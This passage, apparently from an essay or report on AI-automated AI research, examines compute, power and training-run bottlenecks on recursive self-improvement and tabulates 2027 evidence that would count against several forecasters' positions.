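An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 800,000 of them need up to 560 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. Better chips use less power for each operation, but not enough to offset fivefold growth in compute for long. Spending also has to rise. AI could help fund this by increasing revenue, and Davidson, Halperin and colleagues argue in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that widespread use of AI could greatly increase economic output. Such gains take longer to arrive than a new training method because people have to build the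 factories and power plants first.

The time a training run takes limits how much pretraining can gain from faster research. Suppose a new base model takes six months of research followed by a three-month training run. If research goes ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 9 months to 3.6, which makes it only 2.5 times as fast. Even instant research would make it only 3 times as fast. A laboratory can use more efficient methods to reach the same loss in a shorter run, but it then gives up the lower loss that those methods would achieve in a full run. It can also keep improving an existing base model through mid-training and reinforcement learning, so the length of a run limits pretraining more than it limits overall progress.

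These limits make a slowdown plausible, but their timing is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* expects a world shortage of compute around 2028. It considers it possible that self-improvement will "fizzle out completely" for lack of compute, or that progress will become extremely fast. METR tentatively found that no bottleneck, including a shortage of text, would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but this finding doesn't extend to 2028.

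Another objection to METR's report is that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities, as sceptics cited in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* point out. METR's finding on training compute addresses only part of this objection, because labs also use chips to run experiments and AI agents. If those uses account for the speedup, it depends on spending that can't keep growing at the same rate.

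### What to look for in 2027

New data may not end the disagreement. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop held in July 2025, where experts split between those who expected rapid automation and those who expected an early plateau. The two groups made different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same evidence could fit both views. Still, some results in 2027 would be hard for each position to explain:

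| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Cotra: the acceleration could compound | Anthropic's models keep improving at about twice the old pace, or more slowly, even as AI does much more of the research |
| Pachocki: a surge of pretraining advances is possible | OpenAI's loss falls no faster than in 2026, and AI contributes only refinements of known methods |
| Cunningham and colleagues: the feedback was too weak in September 2026 | Better measurements for 2026 show that each ECI point already raised research productivity by 15% or more |
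| Naam: the loop must be 5 to 10 times stronger | Progress keeps accelerating while staff and compute stay roughly constant |
| Experimental compute is a tight bottleneck | A laboratory with little extra compute for experiments finds better methods several times as fast |
| Slower compute growth will slow progress | Compute growth drops sharply, and the loss of new base models keeps falling at the same pace |

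Pachocki says only that a surge is conceivable, so a year without one would weaken his forecast but not refute it. A slowdown would also be poor evidence about the feedback if companies chose it, for example by pausing training or accepting the common limits he proposes.

Much of the evidence would have to come from the labs. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running models, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.
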